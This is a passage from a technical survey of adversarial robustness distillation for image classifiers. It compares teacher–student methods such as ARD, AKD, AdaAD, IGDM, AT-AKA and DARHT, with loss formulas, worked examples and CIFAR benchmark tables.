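Goldblum and colleagues had also tried maximising a KL divergence in ARD's attack and found that it lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness. The conflicting results may be due to different temperatures or students. Changing the attack alone doesn't reliably help.

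### IAD and AKD: less reliance on the teacher

A teacher's clean output may be a poor guide for an attacked image if the same attack also fools the teacher. *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* (2021) reports that teachers become less reliable in this way as the student's training goes on. Its method, Introspective Adversarial Distillation (IAD), gives the teacher a different weight for each image:

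$$w\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_T^{\tau}(x)\,\|\,f_S^{\tau}(x')\big) + (1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_S^{\tau}(x)\,\|\,f_S^{\tau}(x')\big), \qquad w = f_T(x')_y^{\,\beta}$$

The weight w is the teacher's probability for the true class on the attacked image, raised to a power β that controls how quickly the weight falls as that probability drops. The remaining weight, 1 − w, goes to the student's own output on the clean image, as in the second term of TRADES. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.55 on the attacked cat image and β is 1, the student's target for that image is in effect 55% the teacher's clean output and 45% the student's, which gives class probabilities of about 0.68, 0.26 and 0.05. The attack is the same as in ARD.

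Adversarial Knowledge Distillation (AKD) guards against a mistaken teacher with the true label instead. Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022), in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, train the student on attacked images with the loss

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(\alpha f_T(x') + (1-\alpha)\,y,\ f_S(x')\big)$$

This method uses the teacher's output on the attacked image, rather than on the clean image as ARD does. Suppose that output is 0.55 for cat, 0.41 for dog and 0.04 for a third class, and the true label is cat. Mixing in the true label, with a weight of α = 0.75 on the teacher's output, gives a target of 0.66, 0.31 and 0.03. The target raises the probability of cat but still reflects the image's resemblance to a dog.

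AKD is more sensitive to a poor teacher than ARD and RSLAD are, because it uses the teacher's outputs on attacked images. The student's adversarial examples often fool a non-robust teacher as well, so the student learns the wrong answers. With an ordinary ResNet-18 as teacher, robust accuracy was 44.63% at α = 0.5 and 39.80% at α = 0.6. ARD and RSLAD avoid this problem by using the teacher's outputs on clean images, where even a non-robust teacher is usually right, which is why ARD still worked fairly well with non-robust teachers.

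### AdaAD and IGDM: the teacher's output around each image

ARD and RSLAD train the student to give the same output everywhere within the attack bound. This is stricter than copying the teacher, whose own output changes somewhat under attack. Adaptive adversarial distillation (AdaAD), from 2023, compares the two networks at the same attacked point:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(f_T(x+\delta)\,\|\,f_S(x+\delta)\big)$$

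The attack searches for the point where the student and teacher disagree most. A change to the input that shifts both outputs in the same way adds nothing to the loss. The student can therefore be as sensitive as the teacher, which may suit a small network better than keeping its output constant. However, the student also copies any mistakes the teacher makes at those points.

Goldblum and colleagues tried a variant of ARD in which the student learned to match the teacher's output on attacked images, but both clean and robust accuracy fell. Their attack maximised the student's error on the true label. AdaAD later used the same target with an attack that maximises the student's disagreement with the teacher.

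AdaAD requires gradients through the teacher at every attack step. On one graphics card, Lee and Chung measured 17.76 epochs an hour and 4.7 gigabytes of memory use for ARD, compared with 1.23 epochs an hour and 26.8 gigabytes for AdaAD.

IGDM, the method in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023), also matches how the outputs change around each image. For a small change δ, a network's output is roughly

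$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \langle \nabla_x f(x), \delta\rangle$$

Subtracting the same expression for −δ removes the constant part:

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x-\delta) \approx 2\,\langle \nabla_x f(x), \delta\rangle$$

If the teacher and student have the same difference, their gradients agree in the direction of δ. IGDM adds a term for this to the loss of another method, usually AdaAD:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AdaAD}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_T(x+\delta)-f_T(x-\delta)\,\|\,f_S(x+\delta)-f_S(x-\delta)\big)$$

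The differences are between logits, so a softmax must convert them to probabilities before the KL divergence can be applied. Matching the gradients directly would be slower because it requires differentiating through a gradient. The differences approximate the gradients better for robust networks than for ordinary ones because adversarial training makes a network's outputs more nearly linear around each image.

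*Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* confirms that the extra term brings the student's gradients closer to the teacher's and improves robustness. The two networks' outputs also agree more closely under random noise, so the match extends beyond the attack used in training.

### Teacher-favourable examples

*Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) presents CGARD, a method that also searches for changes that make the image easier for the teacher. For each training image, CGARD looks for two altered versions within the usual bound, $x_S$ for the student and $x_T$ for the teacher. The search maximises the disagreement between the student's prediction on $x_S$ and the teacher's prediction on $x_T$, measured by the average of the KL divergences in both directions.

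There is one constraint: the teacher must give the true class at least as high a probability on $x_T$ as on the clean image. If a step breaks this rule, $x_T$ goes back to the clean image. The student then trains on

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_T(x_T)\,\|\,f_S(x_S)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_T(x_S)\,\|\,f_S(x_S)\big)$$

with α = 0.7. The target is in effect a mixture of the teacher's output on its favourable image and its output on the student's adversarial example.

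Li and colleagues justify this with the teacher's margin, the difference between the true class's logit and the next highest. A probability of 0.70 for the true class guarantees a margin of at least 0.85, and 0.90 guarantees at least 2.2. If the logits have Lipschitz constant L, an attacker has to move the image by at least the margin divided by 2L to change the teacher's decision. The teacher is therefore harder to fool at a favourable point. But it doesn't follow that its output there is a better target for the student, and a more confident output can contain less information about the other classes.

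A ResNet-18 trained using CGARD with a WideResNet-34-10 teacher reached 52.46% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 52.02% for AdaAD and 51.49% for RSLAD. Across two datasets and two students, CGARD beat the best competing method by 0.44 to 0.72 points. Li and colleagues did not include IGDM in the comparison and do not report the variation between runs, which matters when differences are this small. Removing either loss term lowered accuracy to about 51.8%, slightly below AdaAD. Finding the two images one after the other instead of together lowered it to 51.01%.

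### The methods under the same teacher

Published results for these methods are hard to compare because each paper uses its own teacher and settings. Lee and Chung trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 with six of the methods, using the same 200-epoch schedule. Their main teacher was Chen2021LTD, a WideResNet-34-20 from RobustBench with 86.03% clean accuracy and 57.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. They also used a WideResNet-34-10 from RobustBench with 56.94% accuracy under AutoAttack. The training times below are calculated from the speeds they measured and would vary with the teacher's size.

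| Method | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, smaller teacher | Hours for 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no teacher | 82.70% | 48.81% | 46.46% | – | – |
| IAD | 84.64% | 53.10% | 48.67% | 50.55% | 18 |
| ARD | 85.57% | 52.13% | 48.78% | 50.82% | 11 |
| AKD | 84.51% | 52.17% | 49.03% | 50.95% | 11 |
| RSLAD | 84.12% | 54.68% | 50.58% | 52.21% | 18 |
| AdaAD | 85.10% | 56.57% | 52.43% | 53.24% | 163 |
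| IGDM | 85.31% | 57.28% | 52.55% | 53.45% | 171 |

Every student beats TRADES on both clean and robust accuracy, so distillation is not just trading one for the other here. The methods rank in the same order with both teachers. All the students did better with the smaller, slightly less robust teacher, and this pattern is much stronger with other teachers.

The scores of IAD, ARD and AKD are too close to rank the methods, because repeated runs of ResNet-18 in the same study had standard deviations of up to 0.57 points, although most were smaller. IGDM's lead over AdaAD on CIFAR-10, 0.1 to 0.2 points, is also too small to mean much, and Lee is an author of IGDM. On CIFAR-100, with a different teacher and much more weight on the gradient term, the lead was 1.7 points.

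AdaAD has a clearer advantage over RSLAD, at 1.0 to 1.9 points, but AdaAD took about nine times as long to train. The advantage may also depend on the student, since Li and colleagues found AdaAD half a point ahead of RSLAD for ResNet-18 but 0.3 points behind for MobileNetV2. RSLAD is probably the better choice when computation is limited.

The size of the gain depends on the baseline too. TRADES reached 46.46% in Lee and Chung's study but 49.23% in Zi and colleagues' study, where ARD did no better. Distillation can also look better if the baseline suffers from robust overfitting. Plain adversarial training reached 40.85% in Lee and Chung's study, whereas Zi and colleagues got 45.83% from the best checkpoint and 43.64% from the last.

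### What the student gains from soft labels

Soft labels might help because they show which classes resemble each other, because they are less confident than hard labels, or because they smooth over wrong and ambiguous labels in the dataset. Seguin and colleagues tested some of these explanations by changing a robust teacher's logits before training a student on them. The teacher and student were both ResNet-18s, and the student was trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images. They measured robust accuracy under the first two attacks in AutoAttack.

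| Logits used for training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Highest logit kept, the others shuffled | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| As above, with the teacher's mistakes corrected | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| Robust teacher's values in an ordinary network's class order | 87.9% | 0.0% |

Shuffling all but the teacher's highest logit leaves its confidence unchanged but destroys the information about similar classes, and this cut the student's robust accuracy by more than half. Keeping the top three logits preserved almost 80% of the student's robustness, but preserving 99% required the top seven of ten. The logits therefore contain useful information even about classes to which the teacher assigns a fairly low probability.

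The remaining 13.3% came from the teacher's mistakes. The teacher misclassified 19.6% of the training images, and when Seguin and colleagues swapped its top logit with the true class's logit on those images, the student lost its robustness. A plausible explanation is that an ordinary network recognises these images by patterns an attacker can easily change, and that training on labels that contradict those patterns makes the student rely on them less.

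The last row combines the robust teacher's logit values with the class order from an ordinary network. The student learned from targets with the robust teacher's confidence for every image and still had no robustness, so low confidence alone is not enough. The test doesn't isolate the effect of class similarity, though. Ordinary networks rarely misclassify their training images, so using their class order also removes most of the robust teacher's useful mistakes.

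These results apply to clean-image distillation, where the soft labels have to provide all the robustness. Zi and colleagues ran a similar test with attacks during training. They trained a ResNet-18 with RSLAD on three kinds of soft label and measured accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Soft labels | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 47.88% | 43.92% |
| Ordinary teacher | 42.87% | 42.08% |
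| Robust teacher | 51.49% | 51.32% |

Label smoothing takes some probability from the true class and spreads it evenly over the others, so it lowers confidence without showing which classes are similar. Training on the robust teacher's labels did 3.6 points better than smoothing at the best checkpoint and 7.4 points better at the end of training. Information about particular images and classes therefore still matters when the student trains on attacks, and it seems to protect against robust overfitting. The ordinary teacher did worse than smoothing, probably because its outputs were close to hard labels. The robust teacher's labels may also differ from the smoothed ones in average confidence, which could explain part of their advantage.

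Maroto and colleagues used teachers and students of the same size to rule out the effect of a larger teacher. With a robust teacher, AKD raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 46.99% to 47.66% on CIFAR-10 and from 19.67% to 24.61% on CIFAR-100. They attribute the larger gain on CIFAR-100 to its many similar classes. But a WideResNet-28 trained with generated images gained 3.1 points on CIFAR-10 and only 1.1 on CIFAR-100, which doesn't fit that explanation. The ResNet-18 may have gained more on CIFAR-100 because it overfits more there.

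Early-stopping results from Maroto and colleagues suggest that the teacher's confidence matters. The best ResNet-18 teacher was one they stopped at epoch 30 of 50, before it became too confident on its training images. Stopping the WideResNet teacher early did not help, and the student's robust accuracy fell from 60.55% to 59.97%. They suggest that the generated images and other data augmentation had already delayed memorisation. The student's outputs also stayed less confident than the teacher's during training.

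Mixing in some true labels helped slightly, even with a robust teacher. For the WideResNet, a 20% share raised robust accuracy from 60.55% to 61.23%, whereas in clean-image distillation just 1% lowered it by almost ten points. The difference is probably that AKD's student trains on attacked images, so it can't fit the true labels using patterns that fail under attack. The labels can then correct some of the teacher's mistakes.

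To find out which images benefit from distillation, Maroto and colleagues trained networks to distinguish cars from aeroplanes and ranked the images by how hard they were to learn. Under attack, the student gave the correct class a higher probability than the teacher did on hard images, and a slightly lower one on very easy images. This is consistent with less label noise, since wrong and ambiguous labels make images hard to learn, but correctly labelled images can also be hard, such as an aeroplane in front of a complicated background.

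None of these experiments tests label noise directly. A robust teacher even adds errors, judged by the dataset's labels, and in Seguin and colleagues' experiments those errors helped. A direct test would mislabel a known set of training images, train a robust teacher on them and check whether its soft labels recover the correct classes.

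## Combining several robust teachers

A student can also learn from several robust teachers at once, so that one teacher's mistakes matter less. The gains are usually small. Four teachers that differ only in their random starting weights make a student about 0.3 percentage points more robust than one teacher does, and teachers with different architectures seem to help more. AT-AKA, which trains each teacher on a different attacked version of every image, has the best result among these methods, with 54.80% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The reason it works so well is not clear from the published settings. AT-AKA mostly gives more weight to the teacher that does worst on an image, while DARHT, another multi-teacher method, gives more weight to the one that does best.

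### Why different teachers might help

A change to an image that fools one network often fools another of similar design. *Distilling Adversarial Robustness Using Heterogeneous Teachers* (Deng, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes using teachers with different architectures. Most robust teachers are convolutional networks, whereas a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and relates each patch to all the others. Attacks on one of these designs often fail against the other.

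To test this in distillation, Deng and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 students on 1,000 CIFAR-100 images that all the teachers had classified correctly, and measured what share of the successful attacks also fooled a teacher. The share was 46.48% for students with two convolutional teachers, 49.81% for students with two transformer teachers, and 39.58% for students with one teacher of each type. The student of the mixed pair also correctly classified 27.05% of the examples that its transformer teacher got wrong. The next highest figure for any teacher was 7.91%. Deng and colleagues suggest that the convolutional teacher helped the student recover from the transformer's mistakes.

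A theorem in *MMT-ARD* (2025), which applies distillation with several teachers to models that link images and text, helps to show how this could work. Suppose teacher m has weight $w_m$ and margin $\gamma_m$ on a clean image, where the margin is the true class's logit minus the next highest. Suppose also that none of the student's logits differs from the weighted average of the teachers' by more than Δ, and that the student's logits have Lipschitz constant $L_S$. If an attacker moves the image by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, the student's margin is at least

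$$\sum_m w_m\gamma_m - 2\Delta - 2L_S\,\varepsilon$$

The student's answer is safe as long as the average of the teachers' margins exceeds $2\Delta + 2L_S\varepsilon$. The margin of the averaged logits is at least that average. Imperfect matching can lower the true class's logit and raise a rival's by up to $\Delta$ each, which shrinks the margin by up to $2\Delta$. The attack can shift each of these logits by up to $L_S\varepsilon$, which shrinks the margin by up to another $2L_S\varepsilon$.

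Using teachers that differ from each other helps in the first of these steps. Suppose that, for an image of a cat, one teacher gives cat, dog and truck logits of 2, 1.5 and 0, and another gives 2, 0 and 1.5. Each has a margin of 0.5, but their average is 2, 0.75 and 0.75, which has a margin of 1.25. If both teachers had given dog the logit of 1.5, the average's margin would still be 0.5.

However, the bound depends only on the teachers' margins on the clean image, so a confident teacher with no robustness would also satisfy it. The student must also be smooth. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can move a CIFAR image a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74. With a margin of 1.25 and perfect matching, the guarantee then requires $L_S$ to be below 0.36, and matching the teachers on clean images does nothing to ensure that.

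Maroto and colleagues found that averaging an ensemble of adversarially trained networks did not seem to make it more robust than a single network. Any benefit to the student must therefore come from better training targets rather than from a more robust ensemble.

### AT-AKA: a different attack for each teacher

In *Adversarial Training via Adaptive Knowledge Amalgamation of an Ensemble of Teachers*, Hamidi and Ye (2024) vary the attacks instead of the architectures. Mądry and colleagues found that restarted PGD runs end at nearly the same loss, and Hamidi and Ye take this as a sign that the resulting examples are too similar. This isn't conclusive, because very different examples can have the same loss. But *Adversarial Local Distribution Regularization for Knowledge Distillation* (2023) also notes that randomly restarted attacks can end up close together.

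Their method, AT-AKA, trains three large teachers and one small student at the same time, all from scratch. The teachers are WideResNet-34-10s for CIFAR-10 and WideResNet-70-16s for CIFAR-100. For each training image, the method works as follows:

1. Make three copies of the image and add different random noise to each, within the bound of 8/255.
2. Move the copies for 20 iterations so that they raise the teachers' losses but stay apart from each other.
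3. Give each copy to a different teacher, and train that teacher on it with the true label.
4. Combine the three teachers' logits into a single set, $z^T$.
5. Give the student the clean image, and train it on the loss below, where $z^S$ is its logits and q its probabilities.

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(y, q) + \alpha\,\|z^S - z^T\|_2^2$$

The student trains only on clean images, learning to match the teachers' outputs on attacked copies of those images. This avoids having to attack the student, but making the copies takes at least 60 gradient calculations through a WideResNet for every image. RSLAD needs ten, through the small student, although it requires a teacher trained beforehand.

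Step 2 uses Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), an algorithm from statistics. *Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2016) introduced it as a way to approximate a probability distribution with a set of points. The points move towards regions of high probability but also push each other apart, so they don't all end up at the same peak. In AT-AKA, the points are the attacked copies and the teacher's loss takes the place of the log-probability. Copy $x_i$ moves by a small step η in the direction $\phi(x_i)$, followed by the usual projection back inside the bound:

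$$\phi(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[k(x_j,x)\,\nabla_{x_j}L(f_{T_i}(x_j),y) + \frac{\gamma}{n}\,\nabla_{x_j}k(x_j,x)\Big]$$

Here n is the number of copies, $T_i$ is the teacher for copy i, γ sets the strength of the repulsion, and k is a kernel that measures how close two copies are:

$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The first term raises the loss, as PGD does, but also uses the gradients of nearby copies. The second is the repulsive force. Its gradient, $k(x_j,x)\,(x-x_j)/\sigma^2$, points from $x_j$ towards $x$ and so pushes $x$ away from its neighbour.

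The repulsion depends strongly on the kernel width σ. If σ is very large, all the copies follow the same average gradient and barely repel each other. If σ is very small, the kernel is almost zero for any two separate copies, and *Stein Variational Gradient Descent* explains that each one follows its own gradient.

Hamidi and Ye give a kernel width of 0.001, which seems far too small. With pixel values between 0 and 1, two randomly perturbed copies of a CIFAR image are about 1.4 apart, so the kernel between them is about $e^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, which a computer rounds to zero. The repulsion at this distance would be strongest with a width of about 1, a thousand times the published value. With the published settings, the copies would behave like independent restarts of an ordinary gradient attack, so the experiments may have used a different width or scaled the distances.

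Hamidi and Ye found that SVGD produced more varied examples than PGD, but they tested only one image. Ten SVGD examples were on average 4.6 times as far apart as ten PGD examples (78.4 against 17.1 in the ℓ∞ norm). These distances are hard to interpret, because two examples that each stay within 8 of the original on the 0 to 255 scale can't be more than 16 apart. The SVGD examples had a slightly lower average loss (37.8 against 41.2) and about the same highest loss (43.7 against 43.2).

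### Rules for combining the teachers

The published methods use seven rules to weight the teachers. To see how much the rules differ, suppose three teachers give the following probabilities for an image of a cat.

| Teacher | Cat, dog, truck | Loss on the true label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82, 0.15, 0.03 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.61, 0.34, 0.05 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.27, 0.65, 0.08 | 1.3 |

The simplest rule is the uniform average, which Maroto and colleagues use to extend AKD to M teachers. The student trains on attacked images with the loss

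$$\mathrm{CE}\Big(\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{M}\beta_i f_{T_i}(x') + (1-\alpha)\,y,\; f_S(x')\Big), \qquad \beta_i = \frac1M$$

Hamidi and Ye tried four other rules. Three of them combine the teachers' logits using weights based on each teacher's loss. The "Naive" rule uses only the teacher with the highest loss, the "Linear" rule makes the weights proportional to the losses, and the "Soft" rule applies a softmax to the losses.

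Their fourth rule, "Pareto-optimal", works with probabilities. It finds the weighted average of the teachers' outputs that is closest to the student's current output, and uses it as the target in a KL term that replaces the squared difference between logits. The rule comes from multi-objective optimisation. The gradient of the distillation loss for teacher i, with respect to the student's logits, is the student's probabilities minus that teacher's, so the weights that give the closest average output also give the shortest average gradient. If this average gradient isn't zero, a small step against it in logit space brings the student closer to every teacher. However, the rule gives more weight to teachers that already agree with the student, whether or not they are right.

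Deng and colleagues' DARHT weights the teachers by a softmax of their negative losses, so the teacher with the lowest loss gets the most weight. With the cross-entropy loss, each teacher's weight is proportional to the probability it gives the true class. In the Soft rule with β = 1, the weight is inversely proportional to that probability.

The last rule comes from MTKD-AR (Ullah, Zaidi and Munir, 2025). Its formula measures how closely each teacher agrees with the student, using the cosine similarity between their logits, which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The formula does not use the true label, although *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Adaptive Learning-Driven Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation* describes it as weighting each teacher by its prediction performance.

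The table gives the weights for teachers A, B and C. In the formulas, $\ell_i$ is the loss of teacher $i$, $p_i$ its probabilities and $z_i$ its logits. The Pareto-optimal and MTKD-AR weights also depend on the student. To calculate these two, we give the student logits of 2, 1 and 0, as in the earlier cat example, and set each teacher's truck logit to 0.

| Rule | Weight of teacher i | A, B, C |
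|---|---|---|
| Uniform (AKD) | $1/n$ | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Naive (AT-AKA) | 1 for the highest loss, otherwise 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Linear (AT-AKA) | $\ell_i/\sum_j \ell_j$ | 0.10, 0.25, 0.65 |
| Soft (AT-AKA, β = 1) | $e^{\beta\ell_i}/\sum_j e^{\beta\ell_j}$ | 0.19, 0.25, 0.56 |
| Pareto-optimal (AT-AKA) | minimises $\lVert q-\sum_i w_i p_i\rVert^2$, with $w_i \ge 0$ and $\sum_i w_i = 1$ | 0.36, 0.64, 0 |
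| Negative loss (DARHT) | $e^{-\ell_i}/\sum_j e^{-\ell_j}$ | 0.48, 0.36, 0.16 |
| Similarity (MTKD-AR) | $(1+\cos(z^S,z_i))/\sum_j(1+\cos(z^S,z_j))$ | 0.34, 0.34, 0.32 |

Hamidi and Ye write that the Soft rule puts more weight on high-loss teachers than the Linear rule does, but in this example it gives teacher C less weight, 0.56 instead of 0.65. The Soft rule depends on the differences between the losses, while the Linear rule depends on their ratios, which can be large when the losses are small even if the differences are not. With losses of 2, 3 and 5, the teacher with the highest loss gets 0.84 under the Soft rule and 0.50 under the Linear rule. Increasing β also makes the Soft rule put more weight on high-loss teachers, and at β = 2 teacher C would get 0.76.

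The MTKD-AR weights are almost uniform, even though teacher C classifies the cat as a dog. If all the cosines are between 0 and 1, no teacher can have more than twice the weight of another.

### Which teacher deserves more weight

Hamidi and Ye favour the teacher with the highest loss because adversarial training is meant to prepare a network for the worst case. Using that teacher alone could make the student robust to some strong attacks but not others, so they also tried averages. Deng and colleagues favour the teacher with the lowest loss because it is more likely to classify the image correctly. Their rule also avoids tuning a separate weight for each teacher.

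These reasons conflict less than they seem to, because a high loss means something different in each method. AT-AKA gives each teacher its own attacked copy of the image, so a high loss may just mean that the teacher received the hardest copy. DARHT gives all the teachers the same image, so a higher loss means that a teacher is worse at classifying it.

Favouring the worst teacher can still produce a wrong target. In the example, the Linear rule's combined logits correspond to probabilities of 0.41 for cat and 0.52 for dog, so the student would learn to label a clean picture of a cat as a dog. The Soft rule also favours dog, but only by 0.47 to 0.46. The true label in AT-AKA's loss pulls the student back towards cat. A uniform average of the probabilities correctly favours cat, by 0.57 to 0.38.

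Some wrong targets may help. Seguin and colleagues found that students trained on clean images lost robustness when the teacher's mistakes were corrected. AT-AKA's students also train on clean images, so its rules could work partly by passing on more mistakes. Nobody has tested this in AT-AKA.

Lee and Chung proved in a simplified model that when a small student can't learn to classify an image robustly, confident targets make it memorise noise, while uncertain targets prevent this. DARHT's rule favours the teacher that is most confident in the true class, so it could choose the wrong teacher for these images. But a teacher with a high loss isn't necessarily uncertain, because it may be confident in the wrong class. A rule that used entropy instead of loss would distinguish uncertain teachers from confidently wrong ones.

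### Results and ablations for AT-AKA

With the Soft rule and three teachers, AT-AKA's ResNet-18 student reached 54.80% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 31.71% on CIFAR-100. One well-chosen teacher can do almost as well. *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation* (2023), which introduced AdaAD, reports 54.23% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained on generated images without a robust teacher, reached 58.50%.

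The number of teachers made a large difference in AT-AKA. The table shows the student's accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Teachers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.02% | 20.32% |
| 2 | 50.49% | 27.72% |
| 3 | 54.80% | 31.71% |

Hamidi and Ye attribute the poor result with one teacher to SVGD's attacks being weaker than PGD's. With only one copy, however, there is no repulsion, and the update is ordinary gradient ascent. The attack could still be weaker than PGD because the published formula uses the gradient itself instead of its sign, which would make the steps very small wherever the gradient is small. If so, part of the gain from extra teachers may only make up for a weak attack.

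Two ablations on CIFAR-10 help separate the effect of the examples from that of the combination rule. In one, Hamidi and Ye kept AT-AKA but replaced the SVGD examples with PGD examples from different random starts. In the other, they applied their combination rules to RSLAD with three teachers. Both used a ResNet-18 student, and the table again shows accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Rule | AT-AKA with PGD examples | RSLAD with three teachers |
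|---|---|---|
| Naive | 48.28% | 52.17% |
| Linear | 50.02% | 52.62% |
| Soft | 50.51% | 52.27% |
| Pareto-optimal | 50.04% | 52.17% |

With PGD examples, AT-AKA did worse than RSLAD under every rule, so the gain can't come from the rule alone. Switching from PGD to SVGD examples added 4.3 points under the Soft rule. The choice of rule hardly mattered in RSLAD, where the best and worst results differ by only 0.45 points. The RSLAD results are all within about a point of the 51.49% that Zi and colleagues reported with one teacher, so adding teachers seems to have helped RSLAD only slightly.

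The first ablation makes the published kernel width even harder to understand. At a width of 0.001, SVGD amounts to separate gradient attacks from different random starts, which is very close to what the PGD version does. The two should therefore give similar results, but the SVGD result is 4.3 points higher.

When Goldblum and colleagues trained students on clean images with WideResNet-34-10 teachers, the students reached at most 21.69% accuracy under PGD. AT-AKA also trains its students on clean images, yet reports better robustness than methods that attack the student at every step. Unlike the earlier targets, AT-AKA's come from the teachers' responses to attacked images and change as the teachers learn, so the student gets less confident targets early in training. These differences might explain part of the improvement, but the improvement is large enough to need independent replication.

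There are other reasons for caution. Hamidi and Ye tuned α and reported the best result, but didn't mention a separate validation set. The AT-AKA student's accuracy also fell from 64.20% under 20-step PGD to 54.80% under AutoAttack, a drop of 9.4 points, compared with 5.4 for RSLAD under the Soft rule. PGD evidently missed many adversarial examples, so an attack designed for this kind of student might find more than AutoAttack did.

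Hamidi and Ye also tested a version without large teachers, called CAT-AKA. Three networks of the same size train together on different SVGD examples, and each learns to match the combined logits of all three. Any of them can then work alone. The best ResNet-18 reached 60.03% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, about four points below AT-AKA's student. The difference may come from the large teachers or from training for 300 epochs instead of 120. CAT-AKA has no AutoAttack results, which matters because PGD greatly overstated the robustness of AT-AKA's student.

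### Several similar teachers in AKD

Maroto and colleagues tested the plain average with teachers that differed only in their random starting weights. Teachers and students were all ResNet-18s, so the experiment measures the effect of extra teachers without a difference in size. They used three kinds of teacher training: ordinary, fast adversarial with a single-step attack, and adversarial with 7-step PGD. Each entry gives the student's clean accuracy, then its accuracy under AutoAttack.

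| Dataset | Teacher training | One teacher | Four teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 86.28% / 44.63% | 87.27% / 43.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | single-step | 83.80% / 47.05% | 84.05% / 47.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7-step PGD | 82.70% / 47.66% | 82.96% / 47.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | ordinary | 62.09% / 19.56% | 63.72% / 20.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | single-step | 58.38% / 23.44% | 58.79% / 24.64% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7-step PGD | 56.87% / 24.61% | 58.34% / 24.93% |

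Going from one PGD-trained teacher to four added only 0.3 points of robust accuracy on either dataset. This could be chance, since repeated runs varied by more than this in some of Lee and Chung's 2025 experiments. Clean accuracy improved more consistently, and on CIFAR-100 the PGD-trained teachers added 1.5 points. Four ordinary teachers lowered robust accuracy by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10, but Maroto and colleagues had tuned those runs for clean accuracy.

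Several teachers that each take little compute to train can be better than one that takes a lot. Maroto and colleagues estimate that single-step adversarial training takes twice as much compute as ordinary training, and 7-step PGD training eight times as much. Four single-step teachers therefore take about as much compute as one PGD-trained teacher. Students of the four single-step teachers were about as robust as those of the PGD-trained teacher (47.51% against 47.66% on CIFAR-10 and 24.64% against 24.61% on CIFAR-100), and their clean accuracy was 1.4 and 1.9 points higher, respectively.

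The average can also include both ordinary and robust teachers. Increasing the weights $\beta_i$ of the ordinary teachers then raises the student's clean accuracy but lowers its robust accuracy. Other methods set this balance during training.

### DARHT: convolutional and transformer teachers

DARHT gives the student a separate set of outputs for each teacher, as well as its ordinary class scores. With $f_S^{(j)}$ for the outputs that imitate teacher j, the loss is

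$$\mathrm{CE}\big(y, f_S(x)\big) + \sum_{j} w_j\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_S^{(j)}(x)\,\|\,f_{T_j}(x)\big)$$

where the weights $w_j$ follow the negative-loss rule. The input x is a clean image half the time and an attack on the student the other half. The separate outputs mean that the student doesn't have to reconcile the teachers in a single answer. With only one set of outputs, minimising the weighted KL terms would amount to matching a weighted average of the teachers' logits. The student's earlier layers still have to support all the outputs, which could be hard for a very small network.

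Deng and colleagues compared four sets of teachers on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 student. Auto-PGD is the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size.

| Teachers | Clean accuracy | PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two WideResNets | 63.6% | 21.8% | 20.1% |
| Two transformers | 63.8% | 22.6% | 21.0% |
| One of each | 65.4% | 23.7% | 22.9% |
| Two of each | 67.1% | 25.9% | 24.3% |

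The mixed pair beat the two transformers by 1.9 points under Auto-PGD and the two WideResNets by 2.8. Clean accuracy also rose, so the student didn't gain robustness at its expense. Doubling the mixed pair added another 1.4 points. These gains are larger than those from AKD's four similar teachers, but this is only weak evidence that variety matters more than number, because the methods differ in many other ways.

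Another of their comparisons is less useful because the teachers differed in more than architecture. Two adversarially trained ResNets had over 99% accuracy on the training images, the mixed pair had 88.56% and 75.56%, and two transformers had no adversarial training. The mixed pair produced the best student, but the ResNets may have done poorly because teachers that fit their training data almost perfectly tend to give confident labels. For the table above, Deng and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing teachers with training accuracies between 75% and 90%.

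Training the teachers with different algorithms helped less. On CIFAR-10, a student reached 50.6% accuracy under PGD when its WideResNet teacher was trained with TRADES and its transformer teacher with friendly adversarial training, which uses milder attacks. The student reached 49.9% when both teachers were trained with friendly adversarial training.

DARHT's advantage over other distillation methods depends on how you measure it. The next table compares DARHT with RSLAD on CIFAR-100, with ResNet-18 students. One of DARHT's two teachers was the WideResNet that RSLAD used.

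| Attack | RSLAD | DARHT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 34.73% | 40.10% | +5.4 |
| Square Attack | 29.48% | 29.94% | +0.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 28.21% | 27.80% | −0.4 |
| PGD | 31.19% | 27.90% | −3.3 |
| Auto-PGD | 30.52% | 24.70% | −5.8 |

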